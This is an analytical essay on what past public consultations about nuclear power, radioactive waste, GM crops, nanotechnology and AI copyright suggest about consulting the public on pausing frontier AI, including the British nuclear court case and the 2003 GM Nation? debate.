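# What Public Consultations on Past Contested Technologies Predict About Public Input on AI

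## Forms of public consultation and how past cases can inform AI

In a public consultation, an authority asks people outside government for their views before making a decision. Governments have consulted the public on many contested technologies, including nuclear power, nuclear waste, gene research and genetically modified (GM) crops. Some invited anyone interested to a meeting or asked for written comments. Others recruited panels of ordinary people to question experts, or held a vote. Calls in 2026 to slow frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building them) raise the question of what experience with other technologies suggests would happen if the public had a say in whether that work slows or pauses.

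Governments consult the public partly on principle, because people have some right to influence decisions that affect them, and partly because unpopular policies bring protest and distrust. Rowe and Frewer (2000) give both reasons in *Public Participation Methods* and consider the usual objection that lay people know too little about technical risks. One reply is that experts often disagree among themselves. Rowe and Frewer find it more persuasive that risk decisions involve value judgements at every stage, beginning with the choice of which risks to examine. They expect the public to add less to a technical risk assessment than to a choice between values. A decision to pause AI would involve both a largely technical question about how likely a model is to cause serious harm and a value judgement about how much risk to accept in return for its benefits.

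### Who takes part

In an open consultation, anyone may comment or attend, so participants select themselves, and the authority keeps full control of the decision. The most common example is probably the public hearing, where officials present their plans and attendees may speak. A referendum puts a question, usually with two options, to every eligible voter. The voters decide if the result binds the government, but some referendums are only advisory and leave the final decision to parliament.

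For a mini-public, organisers recruit a group of ordinary people to resemble a wider population and discuss an issue. They usually choose by lottery, a method known as sortition, with quotas for age, sex, region and similar traits. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compared 289 such exercises. Four of the types in that collection are the most relevant to disputes over technology:

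- A consensus conference is a Danish format, dating from 1987, in which a small lay panel questions experts and writes a joint report. The average panel had 16 members and met for four days.
- A citizens' jury hears witnesses and gives a verdict or recommendations. Ned Crosby devised it in the United States in 1971, typically for 12 to 24 people; the average across the OECD's cases was 34 people and about four days.
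- A citizens' assembly is a larger body, often of 50 to 150 people, that meets over several sessions and votes on detailed recommendations. The average was 90 members and almost 19 days of meetings, spread over about 11 months.
- A deliberative poll is a survey of a random sample before and after balanced briefing and discussion. James Fishkin developed it in 1988 to measure changes of opinion, so participants normally write no joint recommendation. The average was 226 people for less than two days.

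In all four forms, members normally advise and do not decide. A consultation's name is an unreliable guide to what took place. In Britain, the term "citizens' jury" had a poor reputation by the late 2000s, which is probably why organisers there have since called many jury-sized exercises assemblies.

Consent-based siting applies to a single facility, which the authority builds only where the local community agrees. The community may withdraw during the process. According to the UK government's *What is a Test of Public Support*, building an underground repository for radioactive waste requires both a suitable site and a willing community. UK government policy allows the community to withdraw until it has taken the test of public support, although the local authority makes that decision, not the residents directly.

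### How much power they hold

The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for people who run public consultations, publishes a widely used five-step scale. IAP2 (2019) defines each step by its aim and by the promise the authority makes to the public.

| Step | Aim | Promise to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Help people understand the problem and the options | We will keep you informed |
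| Consult | Obtain feedback on analysis, options or decisions | We will listen, and tell you how your input affected the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout, so that officials understand and consider their concerns | The options will directly reflect your concerns |
| Collaborate | Share each part of the decision, including the drafting of options | We will adopt your recommendations as far as possible |
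| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | We will carry out what you decide |

An earlier IAP2 chart lists public comment, surveys and public meetings under "consult". A binding referendum belongs under "empower". Consent-based siting comes close to "empower" because a community can refuse a site, though it cannot rewrite national waste policy.

Mini-publics have no fixed place on the scale, because their power depends on what the authority has promised. South Korea's government convened 471 citizens for three days in 2017 and gave them a mandate to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. They recommended resuming, and the government did so. The format was a deliberative poll, which academics more often run as an experiment with no official promise. Anyone who proposes "a citizens' assembly on AI" has therefore specified its size and length but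 not how much power it would have.

IAP2's Australasian branch treats different levels of participation as legitimate depending on the goals, the time and resources available and the degree of public concern, so a higher level is not automatically better. It is less clear that the bottom level, "inform", counts as participation at all. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) separates communication from consultation and participation by the direction in which information flows, and a leaflet sends it only one way. IAP2 is considering a similar distinction. It surveyed practitioners on a revised scale until June (IAP2, 2026). According to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), written by a consultant who took part in the discussions, the working group recommended in late July that "inform" stop counting as a level of participation and become an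 activity that supports the others. "Consult" would become "providing input" and "empower" would become "delegating authority". IAP2 had not yet approved the changes at that point.

### What makes a good exercise

Power is only one thing to look for. Rowe and Frewer's 2000 paper sets out nine criteria, and researchers have used them since to judge individual exercises. Five of them, the acceptance criteria, bear on whether the public will regard the exercise as fair:

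- Representativeness: the participants should be a broad sample of the people whom the decision affects. Small groups discuss better and represent worse, so some bias is almost unavoidable.
- Independence: the organisers should be neutral, and the public should be able to see that they are.
- Early involvement: the public should come in as soon as value judgements arise. Asking people to choose between sites for a hazardous plant is too late if nobody has asked them whether the plant is necessary.
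- Influence: the result should have a real effect on policy. Rowe and Frewer also advise sponsors to be wary of binding votes, in case they have to carry out a decision that rests on emotion or prejudice.
- Transparency: outsiders should be able to see how the participants reached their conclusions. If security requires some secrecy, the organisers should admit what kind of information they are withholding and why.

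The other four, the process criteria, concern whether the exercise is competent:

- Resources: participants need information, access to experts, materials and enough time.
- Task definition: everyone should know the scope of the exercise and what it should produce.
- Structured decision-making: the procedure should bring out the reasons behind a conclusion, and keep a few forceful people from dominating.
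- Cost-effectiveness: the expense should suit the importance of the decision.

Rowe and Frewer rated the common formats against this list. Hearings did poorly on both the acceptance and process criteria. Referendums did fairly well on acceptance, since everyone can vote and the result has force, but badly on process, because voters get no structured help in weighing the issue. Consensus conferences and citizens' juries did reasonably well on both, though they got only moderate marks for representativeness and had no guarantee of influence. Rowe and Frewer acknowledge that these ratings are largely their own opinion, and the criteria come mostly from the suggestions of academics and practitioners. The criteria are a sensible checklist, but meeting all nine does not guarantee a better decision.

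It is unclear whether such exercises produce better decisions, despite their popularity. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*, list the benefits that supporters usually claim: better decisions, easier decisions, more trust in those who make them, and more knowledge on all sides. They found "little empirical evidence" for any of these. One reason is that many organisers treat consulting the public as an end in itself, so they count holding the event as success. Another is that evaluation is hard. The same group officially evaluated Britain's 2003 public debate on GM crops. In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) recall that the debate's steering board wrote down its objectives only after some prompting.

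*Democratic engagement and public policy* (2023) still describes a causal link from engagement to better decisions as "yet to be demonstrated". Advocates are more confident. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count over 1,000 citizens' assemblies, juries and similar forums worldwide and cite growing evidence that they reduce polarisation, build trust and generate well-reasoned recommendations. Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext, which promotes such forums. The two sources conflict less than they appear to. Surveys before and after an event can show that its participants became less polarised, but showing that a government made a better decision requires knowing what it would have decided otherwise, which nobody can observe.

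### What a past case can support

A past consultation can support a prediction about AI only if some feature of it, such as an open invitation or a promise to obey the result, caused what followed and would work the same way for AI. The evidence that a feature caused a result is stronger when the two occur together in several cases, especially if those cases have little else in common. For example, if open meetings drew the same kind of crowd in several countries and on several technologies, the format would be a better explanation than anything peculiar to one country.

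There are few comparable cases, so a single unusual one can create or erase a pattern. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 deliberative exercises in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants in all, but national exercises on whether to halt a technology are a tiny fraction of that total. Of the 148 exercises held from 2021 to 2023, 103 were local or regional, and 60 were about the environment. Česnulaitytė's collection had only six full citizens' assemblies, mostly on electoral and constitutional questions.

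The known cases are also not a fair sample. The OECD's 2020 collection included an exercise only if a public authority had commissioned it, the organisers had chosen participants at random, and people had met face to face for at least a day. Those rules exclude open consultations, referendums and the great majority of deliberative polls. Of more than 50 consensus conferences worldwide, 19 qualified. Case studies have a different bias, since scholars are more likely to write about a major success or a public dispute than about a report that a ministry ignored. When an ordinary exercise is evaluated, the organisers often do it themselves, and Rowe and colleagues observe that organisers tend to report only the positives.

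Even in a well-documented case, the consultation's influence may be hard to judge, because the policy might have changed anyway. Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered the constitution's provision on abortion, and the government then called a referendum to amend it. The assembly may have influenced that decision, or the government may already have leaned towards a vote and wanted political cover. The Korean case is easier to interpret because the government handed over the decision before it knew the answer. Such clarity is unusual, and *Maximising the policy impact of PE* (2014) suggests that the main obstacle to tracing influence may be the policy process. It calls on political institutions to set up formal procedures for monitoring how they use the results of public engagement.

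The last difficulty is that settings and technologies differ. Denmark's consensus conferences had a clear effect on policy because their organiser, the Danish Board of Technology, had a direct link to parliament. The same format in Britain had no such link, and Rowe and Frewer use the contrast to argue that political culture helps determine how much influence a consultation has. AI differs from reactors or crops more than Britain differs from Denmark. A waste repository sits in one place, where a community can refuse it. A government that halts a reactor controls the site, but one that halts AI training at home does not control developers abroad.

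Past consultations seem more useful for predicting how consultations on AI will work (who turns up, how the wording of a question limits the answers, when officials ignore advice) than for predicting what the public will conclude. One public's rejection of GM crops is weak evidence of what another would think of AI.

### Three kinds of outcome

People who argue over whether a consultation worked often have different results in mind. One is a change in policy, where the authority does something it would not otherwise have done. Another is a change in opinion, but a survey can detect a shift among 200 participants even if the millions who never attended have not changed their minds. The third is an end to the dispute, when the losing side stops contesting the decision in court, through protests or at the next election.

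Any of these can happen without the others. Participants in a deliberative poll on AI might change their minds but have no effect on a government that never agreed to listen. A government might follow a citizens' assembly's advice and impose a moratorium (a pause by law or official decision) while most voters did not know the assembly had met. Researchers can check for changes in policy and opinion within months by looking at official decisions and repeating surveys. Confirming that a dispute has ended takes years, because opponents who go quiet during a pause may only be waiting for it to expire.

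## Who commissions a consultation and which questions it leaves open

Whoever commissions a consultation chooses when to hold it, what to ask and which answers to offer. Researchers use the term "framing" for the choice of which questions and options to treat as open. Framing matters most when a government already favours one outcome, because opponents of that outcome must then decide whether taking part could change anything.

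### Britain consults twice on nuclear power

In a 2003 policy paper, the British government called nuclear power economically unattractive and proposed no new stations. It left the option open and promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build. Ministers announced a review of energy policy in November 2005, consulted for 12 weeks, and backed new stations in July 2006. Greenpeace went to the High Court, arguing that the government had broken its promise.

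Mr Justice Sullivan agreed in February 2007. *Power hungry*, by the lawyers Thornton and Edwards, sets out his objections. The consultation document read like an "issues paper", which raised topics for discussion and proposed nothing. It gave no substantial information on economics or waste, although the government had named both as obstacles in 2003. Nearly all the useful material on both came out after the consultation had closed. The document was also misleading about waste. The government's advisers, the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), had begun their own work with an open list of options. They published a draft report two weeks after the consultation deadline, according to Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007). The judge held that fairness required a chance to comment on it.

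English courts apply four tests to a consultation, all procedural. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. Sullivan said that a court should step in only when something has gone "clearly and radically wrong", and that the decision itself would be hard to challenge without bad faith or manifest absurdity. He declared the 2006 process unlawful but, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*, did not grant Greenpeace's request to quash the decision. Public Finance's *DTI stays firm on nuclear policy* (2007) reports that the prime minister, Tony Blair, said "this won't affect the policy at all". He said so before the repeat consultation had opened, which is hard to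 reconcile with the requirement to consult at a formative stage.

The second consultation ran from May to October 2007 and was much better prepared. The government now stated a preliminary view, that energy companies should have the option of investing in new nuclear stations, and published evidence on 11 topics, including economics and waste. The Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Meeting the Energy Challenge* (2008) lists 2,728 written submissions, 13 meetings with interested organisations and nine with communities near existing nuclear sites. Nearly 1,000 people, recruited to resemble the population, also attended one-day workshops in nine towns and cities. World Nuclear News' *UK public has its say on nuclear energy* (2007) reported that about 44% of them supported the option of new nuclear, though this does not mean that most of the others opposed it.

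Greenpeace, which had gone to court to get a proper consultation, walked out of this one. According to Powerbase's *Opinion Leader Research*, Friends of the Earth, WWF and Green Alliance left too, saying that the government was distorting the evidence. openDemocracy's *Problems with the nuclear consultation* (2007) cited research in which people accepted nuclear power more readily when it was presented as a partial response to climate change, and argued that the government relied on that framing when it introduced the subject.

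Greenpeace complained about the workshops to the market research industry's own disciplinary body, the Market Research Standards Board, which upheld the complaint in one respect in October 2008. Opinion Leader, the research company that ran the workshops, had shown drafts of its handouts to a citizens' advisory board, a trial audience of 30 people, and a group of outside organisations that included environmentalists and the nuclear industry. But the government department, which had a declared view and was paying for the work, received the last round of comments from those organisations and decided how to answer them. Opinion Leader approved the changes without seeing all the comments, kept no record of who had changed what, and did not review the finished handouts as a whole. The Standards Board found information that was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced enough to create "a material risk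 of respondents being led towards a particular answer". It did not find that anyone had set out to mislead respondents, and nobody can say how much the 44% would have changed with better handouts.

Nine months earlier, in January 2008, the government, now under Gordon Brown, had announced that companies could build nuclear stations. It wrote that the consultation "was not a referendum" and that it had given more weight to arguments than to numbers. In response to what people had said, it decided that operators would have to put aside money for the full cost of dismantling their stations and for their share of waste disposal. A new board would examine those funding plans, and the nuclear inspectorate would get more resources. Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach* reported that, after the standards ruling, the government said the criticism did not undermine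 its decision.

The court case led to a delay of about 18 months and a far better-informed consultation, and the public's concerns shaped the conditions on which companies could build. But there is little sign that the main question was ever open. Daily Research News Online's *MR Case 'Could Spark More Challenges' to UK Nuclear Plans* (2008) describes a law firm's warning to the department that legal challenges could set the programme back by a year or more if the outcome still looked like "a foregone conclusion".

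### Opponents who stop the meeting

Opponents in France disrupted meetings rather than leaving, as those in Britain had done. France's permanent National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP) organises debates on large projects and national policies but does not decide on them. In October 2009, at the request of several ministries, it opened a national debate on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, with 17 meetings planned around the country. The state was already investing in the field, notably in Grenoble. An activist group there, Pièces et main d'œuvre, argued that the debate existed to make people accept a choice the government had already made. Its slogan was that to participate is to accept. Protesters shouted speakers down and forced the organisers to abandon several meetings. The CNDP had designed the debate to be open to everyone, but it tightened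 entry, then held the last sessions behind closed doors and relayed them over the internet.

Much the same happened in 2013 with Cigéo, the planned deep repository for France's most dangerous radioactive waste, near the village of Bure in eastern France. A 2006 law had already made deep disposal the reference solution and set a timetable for it. Opponents therefore saw nothing left to debate, and they broke up the first meeting, in Bure, soon after it began. The CNDP replaced public meetings with online debates between experts who disagreed, extended the schedule by two months, and convened a panel of 17 lay people on the model of a consensus conference. In early 2014, the panel reported that the timetable was too hurried and asked for trials in real conditions before any final commitment, though it did not reject deep disposal. Andra, the agency in charge of the project, then added a pilot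 phase and delayed its schedule.

The panel won a real concession, which a hall full of shouting people probably could not have done. But the organisers had not answered the protesters' complaint. They had replaced a forum that anyone could disrupt with one whose members they recruited, and the concession concerned how fast to go. A desire for publicity cannot fully explain why critics rejected such consultations, because those in Britain in 2007 and in Germany in the early 1990s gave up their seats without a disturbance. Still, some of the protesters might have disrupted any debate, however open, since a cancelled meeting attracts more press than a speech from the floor.

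### What sponsors want, and which objections count

A sponsor may want something from a consultation other than an answer to its question. *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow 2007) examined state-sponsored exercises on GM crops in Denmark, Germany, France and Britain and found that the sponsors had overlapping and sometimes contradictory aims. Some wanted to educate the public or counter views they regarded as extreme, some to find out what people thought, and some to manage a conflict. A sponsor can achieve any of these aims without changing its policy. An exercise meant to educate succeeds if participants leave better informed, and one meant to manage conflict may succeed if opponents take part.

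He also claims that the framing determines which objections count. The German case, which Levidow (2009) describes at more length in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology*, is an example. From 1991 about 50 participants, including supporters and opponents, regulators, farming associations and consumer groups, assessed crops genetically engineered to resist weedkillers. A ministry that was promoting biotechnology funded the exercise. Environmental groups wanted to compare these crops with other ways of controlling weeds. The organisers refused, so participants examined the consequences of the technology rather than possible solutions to the problem of weeds.

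The burden of proof followed from that starting point. Critics had to produce evidence of a specific risk to justify a ban, while supporters were supposed to show benefits but faced no consequence if they failed. Scientists had done little research on the risks at that stage, so this rule largely decided the outcome. Where critics did point to a risk, supporters replied that ordinary crops and weedkillers posed similar ones and that existing regulation could deal with them. The procedure could not take account of objections to intensive farming as such. The environmental groups withdrew before the end. One of their experts complained that it was possible to "destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people".

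The coordinator, Wolfgang van den Daele, replied that the groups' real quarrel was over social goals and who decides them, and that they had presented it as a dispute about risk. He argued that people who claim scientific support for their position must accept scientific judgement on the facts. His argument is fair but incomplete. The groups had asked for a wider comparison, in which they could have argued openly about goals, and the organisers had refused.

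Denmark started from the opposite rule, a 1986 law that banned the release of genetically modified organisms unless the ecological consequences were sufficiently understood. A lack of evidence therefore counted against the technology. Parliament also funded environmental groups and trade unions to stimulate debate. In 1987 a consensus conference recommended excluding animals from the national gene technology programme, and parliament agreed. Danish regulators later examined how GM crops would affect farming and weedkiller use in general, while the dominant EU states took the benefits for granted. But even in Denmark, when a lay panel raised concerns about the power of monopolistic companies in 1999, the response was limited to tighter rules on biological risk.

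Levidow concludes that these exercises made governments answer, to some extent, for how they regulated the technology but not for the decision to pursue it. He also cites Britain's 2003 debate on GM crops, which kept the public discussion separate from the reviews of the science and the economics. His evidence is limited because he chose prominent controversies, relied mostly on other people's accounts, and attended only parts of two of the events. Still, the 2007 nuclear consultation, which concerned a different technology, closely fits his conclusion.

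### May a government consult only on "how"?

There is a reasonable case for consulting the public only on how to carry out a project. Voters elect governments to make large decisions. A party that wins an election on a promise to build reactors, or a parliament that passes a law choosing deep disposal, has already decided whether to go ahead. Reopening that decision in every consultation would give the people who choose to take part a second vote, and a project that needs ten consultations would rarely survive all ten. Asking only about the means may also be more honest than inviting opinions on something that is no longer in doubt. Levidow himself notes that critics of these exercises often write as if the government had no agenda of its own and no wider duty to representative democracy.

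The reply is sound where an elected body has decided the prior question and the sponsor says so at the start. It fails for Britain in 2006, because the government had promised to consult on whether to build and then did not do so properly. Cigéo is a harder case. The French parliament had legislated, so the CNDP could reasonably treat the principle as settled, but the word "debate" suggested to longtime opponents of the repository that the principle was still in question. The reply is weaker for nanotechnology, because the commitment had come largely through research budgets, which few voters hear about.

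### A preferred option that lost

Britain's consultation on copyright and AI stated its preference as openly as the 2007 nuclear consultation had, and it ended differently. It ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and asked whether developers should be able to train AI models on books, music and other protected works without permission. The government offered four options:

- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
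- Option 1: require a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: allow data mining of protected works, with no way for their owners to refuse.
- Option 3: allow it unless the owner opts out, with rules on transparency. The government preferred this one.

The consultation received 11,520 responses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports that, of the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that used the online form, 88% wanted licences in all cases, 7% wanted no change, 3% backed the government's option and 0.5% backed the broad exception. The respondents were volunteers, many of them from the creative industries, and over 3,000 responses followed campaigners' templates. The 3% is therefore a poor measure of public opinion, but it does indicate how strongly an affected industry objected. About 80 officials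 read the responses, after the government promised that a human would analyse every one without AI.

In March 2026 ministers dropped their preference. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid developments in AI and abroad. The government promised not to introduce reforms until it was confident that they would work for both creators and the economy. Its position had barely changed by the autumn. In August it responded to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, by saying that it was still studying what transparency could achieve. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended. In her letter, the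 House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked who was now in charge of the subject and when a consultation on AI imitations of people's voices and faces, due that summer, would begin.

The government's preference survived in 2008, on nuclear power, but not in 2026, on copyright. One difference is that opponents of the copyright plan could tick a box for what they wanted, which produced a percentage that embarrassed the government. People could also say no in the nuclear consultation, but ministers had announced beforehand that they would give arguments more weight than expressions of support or opposition. Parliament probably mattered more. Copyright became a major topic in the debates on a data bill while the consultation was open, and the resulting Act required ministers to report on all four options. The preferred option also had few firm supporters, since some AI developers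 and researchers thought it stricter than the rules in competing countries.

The respondents defeated the government's plan but did not get what they had asked for. By late 2026 Britain still had its existing copyright law, in effect option 0, which 7% of them had chosen.

### Canada's 30 days

When Canada's government consulted on a new AI strategy, it named no preferred option but controlled the timetable and the list of topics. The online consultation, which officials called a "sprint", ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions under eight headings, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). A government-appointed task force of 28 members advised separately. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa points out that the ministry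 did not extend the public deadline, and that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil-society groups and anyone with a full workload.

*An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) describes how the ministry used four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to read the submissions and pick out common themes. All four companies have a stake in Canadian AI policy. Nobody has shown that this affected the results, but a sponsor worried about appearances might have avoided this arrangement, as Britain did.

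Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) lists the summary's main themes as safety-focused research, transparent and risk-based regulation, Canadian-controlled infrastructure, AI literacy and strong security. These themes address how to do AI well. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* criticized the summary for not making clear who held the views it reported, or how many people did. The ministry had published the responses, however, so journalists could count them themselves. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* found the public divided between AI's economic potential and its risks. A spokesperson for the minister would not comment on how officials had weighted the responses.

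Civil-society groups responded with their own "People's Consultation on AI". They can choose the questions and the timetable, but no minister has promised to consider the results. Levidow expected this kind of response. He thought that making technology more democratic would depend on forms of participation that governments neither sponsor nor welcome.

The official strategy, "AI for All", was in place by October 2026, when the prime minister set up a national council to advise on its development. In AI by All's open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, civil-society groups objected that the council had researchers, investors and executives but no clearly designated member from a community organisation. They listed the 30-day sprint among the government's failures to earn trust, and asked for a permanent role in place of "consultation after major decisions have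 already been shaped".

### Asking about a pause

A government that asks the public "How should AI be made safe?" assumes that development will continue. Someone who thinks no existing method makes the next generation of models safe enough has to recast that belief as a request for better testing, much as the German critics had to recast an objection to intensive farming as a claim about weedkiller. Judging by past consultations, the result would probably be a set of conditions, such as inspections, liability rules and money for regulators. Some of those could be valuable, as Britain's rules on nuclear waste funding were. But the people most in favour of a halt would be the most likely to boycott the consultation, so the summary would show more agreement than exists.

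"Should frontier training pause?" includes a halt as an option, but it is not neutral either. Supporters may disagree on whether the pause should last six months or ten years, apply in one country or all of them, and cover every large model or only those above some threshold. If the ballot leaves this open, ministers can choose whichever version suits them. The question also needs to specify what date, finding or decision would end the pause. "Pause until developers show that their models are safe" puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Danish law of 1986 did. "Pause if regulators find a serious danger" puts it on critics, as the German organisers did, and critics of AI would be at a greater disadvantage because developers hold most of the evidence. The sponsor's choice of wording could therefore lead to opposite policies even if public opinion were the same.

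The sponsor also benefits from deadlock. Britain's copyright consultation produced no agreement, and the old law stayed in force while ministers gathered evidence. If a consultation on pausing AI ended the same way, developers would keep training models in the meantime.

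## Who takes part and how far they resemble the public

However fair its questions, an open consultation collects answers only from the people who take part. Participation takes time, often a whole evening, and people with strong views are more willing to give it. The best-documented example is GM Nation?, the debate on GM crops that Britain's government sponsored in 2003. Independent researchers followed the debate from the inside, then put the same attitude questions to a sample of the whole population, a check that few open consultations get.

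### How GM Nation? came about

British supermarkets sold GM tomato paste in the mid-1990s with little opposition. Opposition grew when North American soya began arriving unlabelled, with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. In 1998 the government started farm-scale trials, which compared wildlife in fields of weedkiller-tolerant GM crops with wildlife in conventional fields. The Ecologist's *Debate, What Debate?* describes a voluntary agreement that the industry would not grow GM crops commercially until the results came out. Campaigners attacked some of the trial sites.

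The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC), a government advisory body with members from different sides of the argument, proposed the public debate. In 2001 it argued that the trials alone should not decide whether farmers could grow GM crops. Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, confirmed in July 2002 that a debate would take place. The Royal Society's *GM Science Review* (2003) explains that two other inquiries ran alongside it, a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits by the government's Strategy Unit. Both reported in July 2003, according to the journalist Michael McCarthy, so most participants in the debate did not have their findings.

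Professor Malcolm Grant chaired an independent steering board whose members held a wide range of opinions. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* puts the budget at £500,000 and reports that many people thought this was too little, though the government disagreed. The budget did not cover an evaluation, so the board did not pay the researchers who became the official evaluators.

The board let ordinary people help choose the questions, unlike the sponsors of Britain's nuclear consultations and France's nanotechnology debate. In November 2002 it held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people each, eight of them for people with no active involvement in the issue. Participants' concerns, such as choice, trust and uncertainty, shaped the material for the main debate, which lasted only six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003.

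### Who came

The debate opened with six large meetings, in Birmingham, Harrogate, Taunton, Swansea, Glasgow and Belfast, which drew about 1,000 people in total. Councils and other large organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups held hundreds. Estimates of the total number of meetings range from 400 to 700. The organisers thought that about 20,000 people had attended a meeting, but a New Scientist report reproduced in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* gave a figure of at least 8,000. Anyone could also fill in a feedback form with 13 questions about attitudes to GM. The organisers received 36,553 forms, about half on paper and half through the debate's website.

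At the large meetings, people sat in small groups, elected a moderator and discussed whatever aspect of GM they liked. The organisers supplied booklets of arguments for and against but allowed no time to read them. Rowe and colleagues collected 620 questionnaires at the end. About two-thirds of the respondents had a degree, compared with 19.6% of the population aged 16 to 74, and three in ten had a postgraduate degree. Their average age was about 50. Men and women came in almost equal numbers, so checking the sex ratio alone would not have shown that the group was unrepresentative.

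Most participants (57%) recognised that they were not a fair cross-section of the public. 78% felt able to have their say, and 61% thought the organisers were not promoting a view. But 72% did not expect the government, which sponsored the debate, to take their feedback seriously, and almost 80% thought the debate had come too late to influence policy. That belief probably affected attendance too, because people with mild views have little reason to give up an evening if they expect to be ignored.

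The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented GM companies, claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the feedback forms. It relied on cluster analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of similar answers. Grant rejected the claim. Campaigners may well have sent many supporters to the website, but cluster analysis cannot establish this, because anyone firmly opposed to GM would answer 13 questions about it in much the same way with or without instructions. The timing of the forms does not establish it either. Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament's proceedings, puts the number received by 11 July at just over 17,000, so more than half of the total arrived in the final week or later, but most deadlines produce a late rush.

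### Three measurements of the same public

The steering board had foreseen that volunteers might not be typical, so it recruited ten small groups, 77 people in all, to reflect the make-up of the population. It excluded anyone with much prior involvement in the issue. These "narrow-but-deep" groups included few people but gave them more time. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, members read the official material, looked for more on their own and kept diaries. They filled in the standard feedback form at the start and again at the second meeting.

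As a third measurement, the evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to interview 1,363 people in their homes between 19 July and 12 September 2003, just after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the full results.

| | Feedback forms | Recruited groups | MORI survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36,553 | 77 | 1,363 |
| How they came to take part | They volunteered | Recruiters sought a cross-section | Interviewers filled quotas |
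| Position on GM | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain; 2% would accept them in any circumstances | Favoured delay over abandoning GM | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, 39% did neither |
| Signs of unease | Only 8% were happy to eat GM food | Almost total uncertainty about long-term effects on health | 85% thought we do not know enough about long-term effects on health |

The form results come from GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, which reprints part of the official report. Another 18% of respondents would accept GM crops if they posed no risk of contaminating other crops, and 13% wanted more research first.

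The 36% figure is about eating GM food and the 54% figure is about growing GM crops, so the difference between them does not measure the debate's bias. Self-selection alone could have made the debate overwhelmingly hostile, without any campaign to pack it. Half of the people interviewed in the survey either took neither side or gave no opinion, and people like that seldom go to a meeting or fill in a form. If everyone who took a side had participated and nobody else had, 73% of the participants would have been opponents. If only people with strong opinions had participated, the figure would have been 85%, since 17% of the public strongly opposed GM food and 3% strongly supported it.

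Unease was not distorted in the same way, because undecided people felt it too. In the survey, 74% agreed that GM food has unknown consequences, and only 19% were confident that the government regulated it adequately. Twice as many people thought the risks outweighed the benefits as thought the opposite. But 56% believed GM crops could help developing countries, and 56% said they had mixed feelings. The committed opponents had much the same doubts as everyone else but had drawn a firmer conclusion from them.

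The steering board's report allowed for this. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes its conclusion that the general population "would prefer caution". The report also concluded that people would want more trials, firm regulation and benefits to society before GM crops went ahead. The survey supports that reading, but not New Scientist's claim that the public "resoundingly rejected" GM.

Surveys have weaknesses too. Polls by the same company found 56% opposed to GM food in February 2003 and 46% in June, and the evaluators' survey found 36% about six months after the first poll, while the undecided share rose. The evaluators' interviewers asked about support only after several questions on risks and other issues, which may have caused some of the last drop. If the evaluators had surveyed people in February, they would have found a majority against GM food and would probably have judged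 the debate much less harshly.

In a letter to Nature, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed the official report's conclusion that the wider public was not "a completely different audience" from the activists. The report had based this conclusion on the recruited groups, which it treated as a control. In reply, the organisers defended the groups but played down the claim. They said the groups were mainly useful for showing how views developed over two weeks, and agreed that members had differed from the people in the open meetings. Few members had arrived with a fixed position, and they expressed more doubt and were readier to see benefits, such as cheaper medicines. Over the two weeks they became more convinced of some medical benefits and more worried about the risks.

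Campbell and Townsend made the stronger case in this exchange. Even a random sample of 77 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. By the second meeting, the members had also spent two weeks reading about GM, so they no longer resembled people who had not. The organisers were still right that the public wanted caution, but only the survey of 1,363 people established this.

### The evaluators' verdict

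Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, call it an innovative experiment, unprecedented in Britain, but find important flaws in its design and execution. They blame shortages of time and money, political pressure, and a lack of people who knew how to design such an exercise. The debate largely failed to meet one of the board's own objectives, which was to reach people "at the grass roots level whose voice has not yet been heard". According to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, the evaluators also thought the board had written its final report too hurriedly, and described its analysis as "methodologically worrying".

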